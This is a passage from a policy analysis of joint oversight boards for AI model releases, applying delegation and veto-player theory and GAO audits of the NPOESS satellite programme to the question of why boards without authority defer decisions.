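# Joint oversight boards for AI model releases: authority, deferral and the lessons of public acquisition

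## What a joint release board would decide

A joint oversight board is a standing body with members from two or more organisations that oversees a matter none of them controls alone. In artificial intelligence, the proposal is that developers, government agencies or both would sit on such a board to carry out release review, which means examining a model before its developer makes it more widely available and deciding whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold it. Governments already run shared purchasing programmes through similar boards. One complaint about those boards is that members who cannot commit their agencies put off critical decisions. Whether the complaint is sound, and whether it would apply to AI, depends first on what the board has to decide and what power it has to decide it.

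At present the developer normally decides alone. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company itself judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, drawing on recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a model that passes may go into internal use and deployment. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves that arrangement in place. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it, the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. Ten earned at least half marks for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions, but only G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, had a dedicated management committee for risk,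 and that committee consists of G42's own officers. (Some of the twelve have rewritten their policies since.)

Other parties can have a large stake in the result. For example, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud platform also offers the model, then found a way around the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off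 for everyone.

Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two weeks of work with the government and Amazon before that, but mentions no standing body on which all of them had a vote. It also lists the federal offices the company had dealt with that spring as the government prepared its June executive order on advanced AI: the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national security agencies. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the directive because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

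### The steps of release

AI models are usually released in steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud, downloadable and fully open. In practice, a board would deal with roughly five steps. The developer's own staff use the model first, followed by selected partners, then customers who pay for a subscription or programming interface, and then the general public. Finally, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others can download and run it themselves. Some models stop at an early step, and the order can vary.

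A joint board should also decide on internal use, because companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. A board that first sees a model shortly before public launch has missed at least one decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

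Releasing a model to partners can be as contentious as releasing it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted to extend access to an earlier Mythos model from about 50 organisations to about 120. White House officials objected, partly on security grounds and partly, one source said, because they feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new users without hampering the government's own use (Hindustan Times, *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*). Two months later the government was approving access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

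The steps differ most in whether anyone can undo them. A developer that hosts its model can change or withdraw it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of deployers so that, if a problem appears, the developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a similar point about structured access, in which the developer can still monitor users and revoke their access. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can stop offering the file, but it can't update or shut down the copies on other people's machines.

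Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Anthropic received the Fable 5 directive at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the same day that it was removing access, so the technical part is quick. But withdrawal does not undo what users have already done with a model, such as finding a software flaw, and customers lost the service for nineteen days. A power to stop a model after launch is therefore very useful at the partner step, somewhat less useful at general access, and almost useless once the weights are released. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude more generally that an irreversible decision can be controlled only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

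A release board's remit also needs a limit. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts strong developer authority over which capabilities to make available, but would give businesses authority over what they do with a model once they have it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws a similar line for a proposed safety board inside a single national AI project. The board would rule on matters such as the internal deployment of a newly trained model, but only on technical safety grounds, and would stay out of geopolitical choices about how to use the system. The paper concedes that technical and geopolitical questions can't be sharply separated.

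### Four stages of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided an organisation's decision process into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying out the chosen proposals) and monitoring (measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly). They grouped initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesised that when the people who manage important decisions do not bear a major share of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give management and control to different people. At the top, a board of directors exercises decision control.

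The scheme applies fairly easily to AI. A product team proposes to release a model at a given step with given safeguards; someone approves the proposal; engineers open access or publish the weights; and someone watches for misuse and later reviews whether the approvers judged correctly. A developer that does all of this itself combines management and control. Fama and Jensen thought this combination was efficient in small firms whose decision-makers risk their own money. But a dangerous model can harm people who have no connection with the developer, which is the main reason to give approval and monitoring to another body.

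This extends their theory, though. They analysed only private organisations that rest on voluntary contracts, and they were concerned with investors' losses. Their boards can also hire, fire and set the pay of top managers. A joint release board could do none of that to a developer, so it would have to rely entirely on its powers over the release.

A decision right is the recognised power to make a specified decision that others must act on. Decision rights come in three common forms.

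| Stage | Advisory board | Board with a veto | Board with delegated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Developer proposes; board may suggest changes | Developer proposes | Developer proposes, within the limits of what the board may approve |
| Approve | Developer decides and may reject the advice | Developer decides, but the board can block | Board decides; no release without its consent |
| Carry out | Developer | Developer, unless the board has blocked | Developer, on the terms of the approval |
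| Monitor | Board sees what the developer shares and may warn | Board can act after launch only if its veto extends that far | Board can demand reports and narrow or withdraw approval, if its mandate includes this |

The differences between these boards are clearest when the board makes no decision. If the board is advisory, the developer can launch the model. The same is true if the board has a veto, unless the rules suspend the launch while it deliberates. If the board has delegated approval, the developer cannot launch without its decision. A default rule, which sets what happens when the board misses its deadline, can reverse any of these outcomes. Anyone worried about slow boards therefore needs to specify whether they fear that delay will allow a launch or prevent one.

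Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count the advisory board as a form of control, because they ask whether an institution can stop a system and exclude the power to recommend a stop or request a delay. This seems right as a test of decision rights, but it is too strict as a description of influence. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a request and does not mention a legal order. A company has more reason to follow advice from a body that could later compel it than advice from a panel of academics.

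### Whose authority

Saying that a board "has authority" may mean that the board as a body can bind others. A statute, contract or charter gives it this power, which makes its votes decisions rather than opinions. Fama and Jensen describe this as joint delegation to several agents, and contrast it with splitting a decision into parts and giving each part to a different agent. Governments could split decisions about AI this way without a board, by letting one agency rule on cyber risks and another on biological risks.

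A member's own authority, as distinct from the board's, is the power to commit their principal, the organisation they represent, without going back to ask. Company directors vote in their own right, so whether they have this power rarely matters, but on a joint board the question could arise at every meeting. The charter may allow the board to approve a release by majority, while a ministry's delegate has instructions to agree to nothing that the minister has not seen. Conversely, a board may be purely advisory, but its members may be senior people with wide mandates who each put its advice into effect in their own organisations. Delegated authority, in the strict sense, is a decision right that a principal hands over in advance and within stated limits, to the board, the member or both. Such delegation can be extensive. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that the US Nuclear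 Regulatory Commission's legal powers rest in practice with nearly 3,000 employees, who oversee 54 nuclear plants.

Someone outside the board would also keep some authority. In Fama and Jensen's account, shareholders delegate most matters to the directors but generally keep a vote on mergers, new stock, the choice of auditor and board membership. For AI releases, governments are likely to hold this reserved power, as in the case of the Fable 5 directive. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the directive, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The same department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose researchers, Anthropic says, tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

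A vote for the launch by a Center delegate on a joint board would have bound the department only if the department had already given the Center authority over that decision. Even then, officials with national security powers could have overruled both the delegate and the board. They could also have lifted the block in stages, much as the government did on 26 June, when a letter to Anthropic allowed it to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

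### What counts as deferral

Deferral means leaving a decision unsettled past the date when it is needed. A board can do this by postponing the item, by referring it back, or by approving something while the real question stays open. An outsider can observe it only if somebody wrote down the question and the date beforehand, and the date has to come from somewhere other than the board's own diary: a planned launch, a statutory deadline, the end of a limited preview. Otherwise the board can always move it. Given a question and a date, the signs are fairly concrete:

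- The item goes to a later meeting and the minutes give no new date.
- The board returns the file to the developer, or passes it to a working group, without stating what is missing.
- The approval depends on a condition that nobody has the job of checking.
- Each round of review brings a request for different evidence, although neither the model nor the known risks have changed.
- A minister or chief executive settles the matter while it is still on the board's agenda.

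None of these proves bad faith or even bad judgment in a single case. A pattern across many decisions would be much more telling.

Waiting can also be the right decision. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in AI policy: officials who respond too early may entrench ineffective rules, and officials who delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. A release board would face the same dilemma on a smaller scale. In a reasoned wait, unlike a deferral, the board names the evidence it wants, who will produce it and by when, which result would lead to which decision, and what access is allowed in the meantime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" where regulators could tell a developer to run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further. That would be a reasoned wait if the regulators also said what the new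 tests had to show, and a referral back if they didn't.

How long a board should wait also depends on whether the release can be reversed. At the steps where the model stays hosted, a board can often get its evidence by approving a small release and watching it, so a long wait needs more justification. Releasing the weights can't be undone, so the board can't test that step the same way, and waiting does less harm than a mistaken approval.

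The GPT-5.6 preview shows how hard the distinction is to apply from outside. OpenAI said that it expected general availability "in the coming weeks" and would continue testing during the preview. OpenAI made the decision to start with selected partners. But the announcement gave no exact date for general access and named no test result on which it would depend, so the plan for general access fits neither description. The parties may well have agreed on more in private, but an observer can't tell without that record.

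A board should decide on time, but it should also be willing to defer a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording, before anyone acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the proposal, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed. The outcome would be added later. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative measure. They also want a named person to own each decision, and they rule out a committee as the owner because responsibility can become unclear in a group. A joint board would find this requirement hard to meet, though publishing each member's vote would partly address it. Their paper makes an argument about institutions and includes no measurements of boards that have tried the scheme.

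### The kinds of evidence

No known study compares AI release boards that hold delegated authority with boards that lack it, though this would be the direct way to test whether authority prevents deferral. Such a study would have little to compare, because the 2025 review of twelve developers found only one management risk committee, and it sits within a single company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still lists deployment decisions as unsettled.

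The available evidence is indirect. Theories of committees and delegation predict when a member without a mandate will delay a decision, but they cannot show how often this happens. Audits of joint acquisition programmes record real delays in decisions, but the products are weapons or satellites and a delay may have several causes. Boards in cloud computing and banking have real approval power, so they can be used to study the opposite case. Records of AI releases are the most relevant evidence but also the most limited. They are largely company announcements and press reports from 2026, in which the developers often describe their own conduct.

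## Theory: why a board without authority puts decisions off

Economists and political scientists have described several reasons a joint board might put off decisions. Some stem from the members' lack of authority. Others stem from the voting rule or from how people assign blame, and would slow down even a board with full authority. Giving members a mandate would therefore remove only some of the delay.

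### Referring questions back

A member who can't commit a principal usually arrives with instructions for the questions the principal expected, but a different one then comes up in the meeting. For example, the developer offers to limit a model to 200 customers instead of 500, and a ministry's delegate has no instructions about 200. The minister may disown her vote if she agrees, but by refusing she may block a compromise the minister would have liked, so it is safer to ask for time. The ministry's staff prepare an answer and the delegate brings it to a later meeting, by which time another member may have changed the proposal again. Auditors made much the same complaint about the Executive Committee of a US satellite programme.

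Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, points out that theorists of representative government since Edmund Burke have valued delegates who come without instructions, because such delegates can reflect on the general interest. In the German and European bodies he studied, governments took part directly, and their immediate interests determined the outcome.

A small calculation shows how much time referral can cost. Suppose that a decision needs a clear answer from five principals, that the board meets every two weeks, and that each principal answers within any one cycle with probability 0.7, independently of the others. An answer, once given, stands. If *n* is the number of principals and *p* the probability of an answer per cycle, the probability that all of them have answered by the end of cycle *k* is

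(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*

This gives 0.7^5, or 17%, for the first cycle, 62% by the second and 87% by the third. The expected wait is the sum, over all cycles from zero onwards, of the probability that somebody has still not answered:

E[*T*] = Σ [1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*] = 1 + 0.83 + 0.38 + 0.13 + 0.04 + … ≈ 2.4 cycles

That is nearly five weeks. A single decision-maker with the same probability of answering needs 1/*p*, or 1.4 cycles, just under three weeks. The 0.7 is invented, so the comparisons are more informative than the totals. Slow principals add more delay than additional ones. Doubling the board to ten principals raises the wait only to 2.9 cycles, but if each of the original five answers with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7, the wait rises to 5.0 cycles.

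| Assumption | Settled in the first cycle | Expected wait in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | 70% | 1.4 |
| Five principals, independent answers | 17% | 2.4 |
| Five principals, who must all answer again after each incomplete cycle | 17% | 5.9 |
| Five principals who always answer together | 70% | 1.4 |
| Five principals, half the files easy and half hard | 31% | 2.6 |
| Five principals, whose members can settle four questions in five themselves | 73% | 1.4 |
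| Five principals, silence counts as consent after one cycle | 100% | 1.0 |

In the worst case, every incomplete round produces a revised proposal that all five principals must review again, and the wait is about twelve weeks. A board could avoid much of this delay by freezing the proposal while the principals consider it.

Correlation between the principals' answers can shorten or lengthen the wait. If every answer depends on the same event, such as the arrival of one test report, the principals answer together and five take no longer than one. But answers may also be correlated because some files are harder than others. Suppose that each principal answers with probability 0.9 on an easy file and 0.5 on a hard one, and that the two kinds are equally common. The average is still 0.7. More files go through immediately, but the average wait gets longer because the hard files take an average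 of 3.8 cycles. Such a board would look efficient on most days but delay the releases that people care about.

Counting silence as consent ends the wait on schedule. However, in 83% of cases at least one of the five principals has not answered when the first cycle ends, so the decision comes on time but with less review. A principal who would rather not be on record can also approve a release by doing nothing. If the rule applies only after two cycles, the average wait is 1.8 cycles and 38% of cases still go through without an answer from every principal.

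A board can avoid most of the delay even if its members have limited mandates. If each of the five members can settle 80% of questions in the meeting and refers only the rest, the board is about as quick as the single decision-maker.

### Unanimity and the default

Referral delays answers, and the answers may be incompatible when they arrive. Scharpf wanted to explain why the European Community had neither grown into a federal state nor fallen apart. He traced its troubles to two conditions. Central decisions depended directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so. He thought the first condition tends to produce the second. In a small group that makes uniform rules for all its members, a cautious government would rather keep its veto than risk being outvoted, even when majority voting would suit it in the case at hand.

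The damage depends on what happens if the members fail to agree. When governments first set up a joint system, each can still act alone if they disagree, so they join only if they expect to gain. Once the system is running and nobody can easily leave, the existing policy continues if they disagree, so a single government that still likes it can preserve it after circumstances have changed. Scharpf's main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy, under which the Community bought up farm produce at prices far above those on the world market. By 1984 the policy cost 16.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account), or 65% of Community spending. Governments agreed to modest changes that year, when the policy was close to bankruptcy and Britain was threatening to leave.

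He expected that members of a running system would usually reach some kind of agreement, because they need one, rather than stay deadlocked permanently. But none of them will settle for less than they already have. In West Germany in the 1970s, the regional governments never flatly refused to work with the federal government on unemployment and inflation. They compromised on policy in return for a better position, and the federal share of total revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983. The equivalent for a release board would be an approval with conditions vague enough for everyone to accept. This would also defer the decision, but it would not appear in a count of postponed agenda items.

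Scharpf calls the arrangement a trap because the members are unlikely to reform it. Even governments that wanted ambitious European policies hesitated to give up their vetoes. He thought unanimity was more promising where members pursue a common goal and settle separately who bears the costs. That might describe a board of technical reviewers better than one of rival developers. He chose his two political systems because their results had disappointed people, so his evidence is more useful for explaining how the trap works than for estimating how often unanimous bodies fall into it.

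*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) gives a more general account based on veto players, the individuals or groups whose agreement is necessary for a policy decision. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their preferences move further apart, and as each group becomes more united internally. Tsebelis measures the scope for change by the set of proposals that could defeat the status quo. A small set allows only small changes, and an empty set allows none.

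For example, suppose three board members must all agree on how many organisations may use a model, from 0 to 100, and their preferred numbers are 20, 60 and 90. Following Tsebelis's assumption, each accepts any number closer to their own preference than the status quo is. If nobody has access yet, the most cautious member will accept anything up to 40, and so will the others, so the board can agree on any number in that range. Now suppose the model goes to all 100 organisations unless the board decides otherwise. The member who prefers 90 rejects anything below 80, so the board can agree only on numbers from 80 to 100. The members' preferences are the same in both cases, and the middle member's preference doesn't affect either range.

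On a release board, then, unanimity favours whatever the default rule provides, whether or not that is the cautious choice. Tsebelis says that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", and he takes no general position on whether quick decisions are better than slow ones. Mylovanov (2004) proved how powerful the default can be in a simpler setting, with one principal and one better-informed agent who can't pay each other. A principal who holds only a veto can obtain any result compatible with the agent's incentives if the principal can choose the default.

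Laboratory experiments support the claim about unanimity. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had groups bargain under either majority rule or unanimity. Costly delay increased under unanimity, both because individuals were more likely to reject an offer and because everyone had to agree. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) then varied the size of the group. They used a standard bargaining game in which one member proposes how to divide a sum of money, the group votes, and a failed proposal leads to another round. Proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, and unanimity took more rounds than majority rule in both small and large groups.

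These experiments isolate the effect of the voting rule well, because the participants controlled their own votes and had no ministry to consult. For the same reason, they do not test the effect of mandates. Participants were also bargaining over money, with no new evidence to wait for and no outsiders whom a hasty agreement could harm.

In Hoffer and Niederjohn's *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (2025), groups chose their own voting rule. They tended towards less restrictive rules when reaching a decision was costly and the external costs (those a decision imposes on people who did not agree to it) were low. A release board would probably face high costs of both kinds, so the result doesn't clearly favour a more or a less restrictive rule for it.

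### Less reason to find out

A board may also defer because its members don't know enough to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A minister with formal authority who knows little about a file will normally accept her delegate's recommendation, which gives him real authority. But if she knows the file, she can overrule him. Aghion and Tirole analysed how the possibility of being overruled affects his willingness to study the file.

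In their model a principal and an agent can choose one of several projects or none. All the projects look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that neither party would choose blindly. The principal's favourite is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth *b* to him. If the principal gets her favourite, the agent receives β*b* on average; if the agent gets his, the principal receives α*B*. The parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1 and are higher when the two parties' interests are closer. The principal learns the value of every project with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. Trying to learn these values reduces each party's payoff by an amount, *g*, that rises more and more steeply with that party's probability of success.

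When the principal keeps the right to decide, the expected payoffs are

*u*(principal) = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

*u*(agent) = *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

With probability *E* the principal is informed and picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the agent's suggestion, if he has one. The agent's research changes the outcome only when the principal is uninformed, so he keeps studying until the disutility of a little more effort reaches (1 − *E*)*b*. If the principal hands over the decision, that limit becomes (1 − β*E*)*b*. This is larger unless their interests coincide completely, so an agent who can't be overruled learns more. The principal learns less, because her research now matters only when the agent has learned nothing.

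The theory therefore implies that members of an advisory board will study an AI model less carefully than members whose decision is final. It gives weaker support to the claim that an advisory board will also put decisions off. The closest equivalent to deferral in the theory is choosing no project, which happens when neither the principal nor the agent is informed. The probability of this is (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) whoever has authority, where *E* and *e* are the probabilities that the principal and the agent, respectively, are informed. Delegating authority to the agent raises *e* but lowers *E*, so it could make choosing no project either more or less likely.

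A simple example, with illustrative numbers that do not come from the article, shows how these effects can cancel out. Let both stakes equal 1, let α and β equal 0.5, and let the cost of learning the answer be the square of the probability of learning it. If the ministry keeps authority, it learns the answer with probability 0.43 and its delegate with probability 0.29. If it delegates, the two probabilities swap. In both cases there is a 41% chance that nobody knows enough to act. If learning costs the ministry twice as much as it costs the delegate, delegation reduces the chance of inaction, but only from 48% to 46%. The case for delegation on these grounds is therefore strongest when board members are specialists and their principals are too busy to follow the subject.

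Authority also affects what members tell their principals. Aghion and Tirole added a stage in which the agent already has information that would help the principal investigate. When their interests differ widely, a subordinate withholds it because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. An independent agent can safely share it. When interests are close and sharing takes some effort, a subordinate may share more than an independent agent.

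An advisory board might do less research than a board with authority, but it might also direct that research less towards its own concerns, which would be an advantage. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, published in the American Economic Review, an expert with delegated authority learns which action suits him best and takes it. An expert who has to persuade a decision-maker knows that she will discount advice based on research into what suits him, so under certain conditions he gathers information that is equally useful to both of them.

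### Blame

If a board approves a model that then causes serious harm, an inquiry can find out when the board approved it and who voted for it. Delay also harms people, but most of them never learn that a board held up a model that would have helped them.

A member who responds to blame will therefore wait too often. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of harm worth 60 units, and that a further test would prevent the harm but users would lose 1 unit from the delay. The expected harm is 0.6 units, so the board should release the model now. However, a member who expects to bear a tenth of the blame for the harm and a hundredth of the blame for the delay compares 0.06 units of expected blame for releasing with 0.01 for waiting, and votes to wait.

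In the Council of Ministers, where governments negotiated European decisions, majority voting became more common in the 1980s. Scharpf reports that some governments then apparently preferred losing a vote to formally agreeing to an unpopular decision that was coming anyway. They seem to have minded the outcome less than being associated with it. He also notes, following the political scientist Paul Taylor, that bargaining tends to fail when a proposal's costs are certain and its benefits diffuse. This only partly fits a release decision, whose benefits are diffuse but whose costs are uncertain.

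More authority could increase this kind of delay rather than reduce it, because a member with a personal mandate can't blame the minister if things go wrong, as a delegate who only passes on the minister's view can. Blame also works differently on a board of developers, where a company whose own launch is waiting knows roughly what each week of delay costs it, while much of the harm from a bad release may fall on other people. The company therefore has a reason to hurry its own model, and may also have a reason to hold up a competitor's.

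### When waiting is worth it

Delaying a decision can be useful while evidence is still arriving, although the argument so far treats delay as a harm. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of containing a fault. Releasing its weights would bring 10 units of benefit if it is safe and do 60 units of harm if it is faulty. Releasing it now is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 3 units on average. A four-week test would reveal any fault with certainty but reduce the benefit of release by 1 unit. Waiting and releasing the model only if it passes is better, because the average is then 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 units.

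If the developer hosts the model instead, it can withdraw access when a fault appears. Say that early withdrawal limits the loss to 5 units and that live use reveals the fault as reliably as the test would. Immediate release is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5 units, which is more than waiting is worth. Waiting also doesn't help if nobody is running a test. For a model that can't be withdrawn, four idle weeks reduce the value of release from 3 units to 2.1. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the decision is hard to undo and new evidence is on its way.

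Aghion and Tirole derived a rule for how long to wait in a related case. The agent has proposed a project, and the principal can study it before approving. The project loses its value at date *T*, so each day of study costs her some profit, and her chance of learning anything new declines as she goes on. If she decides to study the project at all, she should stop at the time *S* when

α = (1 − α) × *f*(*S*)/(1 − *F*(*S*)) × (1 − exp(−*r*(*T* − *S*)))/*r*

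The left side is the share of the project's full profit lost by waiting a moment longer. On the right, *f*/(1 − *F*) is the rate at which the principal can expect to discover the answer if she hasn't already, and the other terms give the value of replacing a bad choice for the time that remains, with *r* as her discount rate. She should wait longer if the project will matter for longer or if she trusts the agent less. A brief look is enough for urgent decisions, and she should approve without looking if she trusts the agent enough. In this model, a poor choice only earns less than the best one, so a choice that could cause large and permanent losses would justify a longer study than the formula suggests.

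An advisory board that holds out for more tests may therefore be doing what a well-run board with authority would do.

### What authority can't fix

Handing over a decision means accepting that the other party may use it for different ends. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating a decision to a better-informed agent with only asking the agent for advice. Delegation is better for the principal as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. When objectives differ considerably, the decision-maker may prefer to keep authority and put up with unreliable advice, according to Foerster and Habermacher's summary of Dessein's result.

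Dessein's comparison is hard to apply to AI releases because a government may know far less than a developer about a new model, which favours delegation, but may also have very different aims, which counts against it. Theorists also haven't settled whether delegation is better than a veto. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, constructed what he considers a reasonable model in which it isn't.

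Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval but the principal can stop the project later. Stopping it causes some loss, so the principal does so only if letting it continue would cause a larger one. This could suit a hosted model, but not one whose weights are public, because that release can't be undone.

A board with authority can still deadlock. Under unanimity, each member with a full mandate is a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. If there is no agreement that all their principals would accept, letting the members vote on the spot does not make one easier to find. The participants in Miller and Vanberg's experiments had complete authority over their own votes and still delayed. In the earlier calculation, a mandate raises the probability of a prompt answer, which may be a refusal.

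A board can also have the right to decide in name only. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve what is in front of them if they get involved only when the documents arrive. A release board would be in a similar position if it first opened a file days before launch or had too many models to review. Its minutes would show no deferrals, but the developer would have real authority.

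Sharing the work among several members can make this worse. If several principals benefit equally from checking a project, and only one needs to find the problem, each has an incentive to leave the reading to the others. Aghion and Tirole show that with a simple quadratic cost of effort, adding principals lowers the chance that anyone finds the problem. If the cost of effort becomes very high beyond a certain point, however, more reviewers can mean better monitoring. When principals have different aims, each may also study the project more carefully because she doesn't trust the others' recommendations. A board whose members have different aims might therefore be well informed but often deadlocked.

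### What records could show

These explanations lead to different expectations about minutes, votes and dates.

| Suspected cause of delay | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Members must refer questions back | Items wait for named principals, and move quickly when principals attend in person or widen the mandates | Items stay open after every principal has answered |
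| Unanimity | Delay falls after a change to majority voting with the same mandates; outcomes stay close to the default | Unanimous and majority boards take equally long over similar cases |
| Members learn too little | Boards whose advice is often rejected ask fewer questions and commission fewer tests; this changes when their decisions become binding | Advisory boards review files as thoroughly as binding ones |
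| Fear of blame | Waits lengthen after a publicised failure elsewhere, without new technical reasons | Waits depend on the risk of the model and not on publicity |
| Value of waiting | Delayed decisions have a test attached and sometimes change with its result; waits are longer for releases that can't be undone | Decisions resume with the same file as before |

Simply comparing boards that have authority with boards that lack it could mislead. Aghion and Tirole expect principals to delegate decisions that matter relatively little to them, and to delegate to agents they trust. If so, boards with authority will tend to receive easier cases and would look faster even if authority made no difference. Following one board through a change in its members' mandates, while the voting rule and the kind of case stayed the same, would be more informative. If the referral explanation is right, the time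 between the last piece of evidence and the decision should then fall, but the time spent gathering evidence should not.

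## What audits of joint acquisition boards found

In May 1994 President Clinton ordered two American polar-orbiting weather-satellite programmes to merge. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a civilian agency within the Commerce Department, ran one, and the Air Force ran the other. The government expected a single system to save money by avoiding duplicate work. Three agencies oversaw the merged programme, the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS), through a joint Executive Committee, but the Defense Department's representative could not commit the department to the committee's decisions.

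The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed NPOESS from 2001. For its 2009 report, *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites*, GAO read the committee's minutes, compared them with the programme's own lists of risks and interviewed officials at all three agencies. By then NPOESS was in serious trouble. The estimates below come from GAO's 2010 report of the same title.

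| Date of estimate | Cost over the programme's life | Launch of demonstration satellite | Launch of first NPOESS satellite | Launch of second NPOESS satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | $7.0 billion | May 2006 | April 2009 | June 2011 |
| September 2004 | $8.1 billion | October 2006 | November 2009 | June 2011 |
| August 2005 | $8.1 billion | April 2008 | December 2010 | December 2011 |
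| June 2006 | $12.5 billion | January 2010 | January 2013 | January 2016 |
| June 2009 | $14.95 billion | January 2011 | March 2014 | May 2016 |

Over the same years the plan shrank from six satellites to four, not counting the demonstration satellite, and from 13 types of instrument to 9. The government was paying twice as much for a smaller system that would arrive five years late. Much of this had causes other than the committee.

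### Who controlled what

NOAA had overall charge of the programme and would operate the satellites, which the Air Force bought. NASA was responsible for bringing in new technology. NOAA and the Defense Department shared the main costs, while NASA paid only for specific technology projects and studies. A joint office did the daily work, and the Executive Committee was supposed to give it policy guidance, secure money and support from each agency, and oversee the results.

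The agencies' written agreements gave the committee three members: the head of NOAA, the head of NASA, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics. The Under Secretary was also the programme's "milestone decision authority", the official who approves a major purchase at each stage and any change to its cost, schedule or functions. Under the agreements, the committee was meant to settle acquisition questions before the Under Secretary made the final decision.

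By the time of the 2009 audit, no Under Secretary of Defense had attended a meeting. The Under Secretary of the Air Force went instead, and was responsible for attending but had no authority to make acquisition decisions. As a result, nobody at the meetings could approve the programme's baseline, the official statement of what it will deliver, when and at what cost.

The NPOESS committee also had less authority than its name suggests, and that authority shrank over time. A 1995 agreement required the Under Secretary to get the other members' concurrence on acquisition decisions, which on paper gave NOAA and NASA a veto. A 2008 agreement, which took precedence where the two conflicted, required the Under Secretary only to consider the committee's decisions. This made the committee close to an advisory board on acquisition questions. A delegate with full authority would have given the Pentagon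 proper representation, but the committee still would not have had the final say.

The Pentagon delegated only attendance at meetings and kept the decisions, which is a little surprising. Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts that principals will hand over decisions that matter relatively little to them, and NPOESS was a small programme by Pentagon standards. At a June 2009 hearing, published as the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Continuing Independent Assessment of the National Polar-Orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System* (2010), Representative Paul Broun described it as NOAA's flagship mission but barely a rounding error in the Pentagon's budget. An editorial in SpaceNews pointed out that the Pentagon sent no witness to that hearing, although the subcommittee had invited one.

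### The decisions that waited

The committee's problems were visible well before 2009. In November 2005 GAO reported that it did not meet regularly and that most of its meetings led to further analysis and review instead of major decisions. By then the estimated cost had passed $10 billion, and the members knew the existing budget was unworkable. They planned to decide in December whether to pay more, launch later or build less, according to Powner (2007), in *Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellites*, GAO's testimony to Congress.

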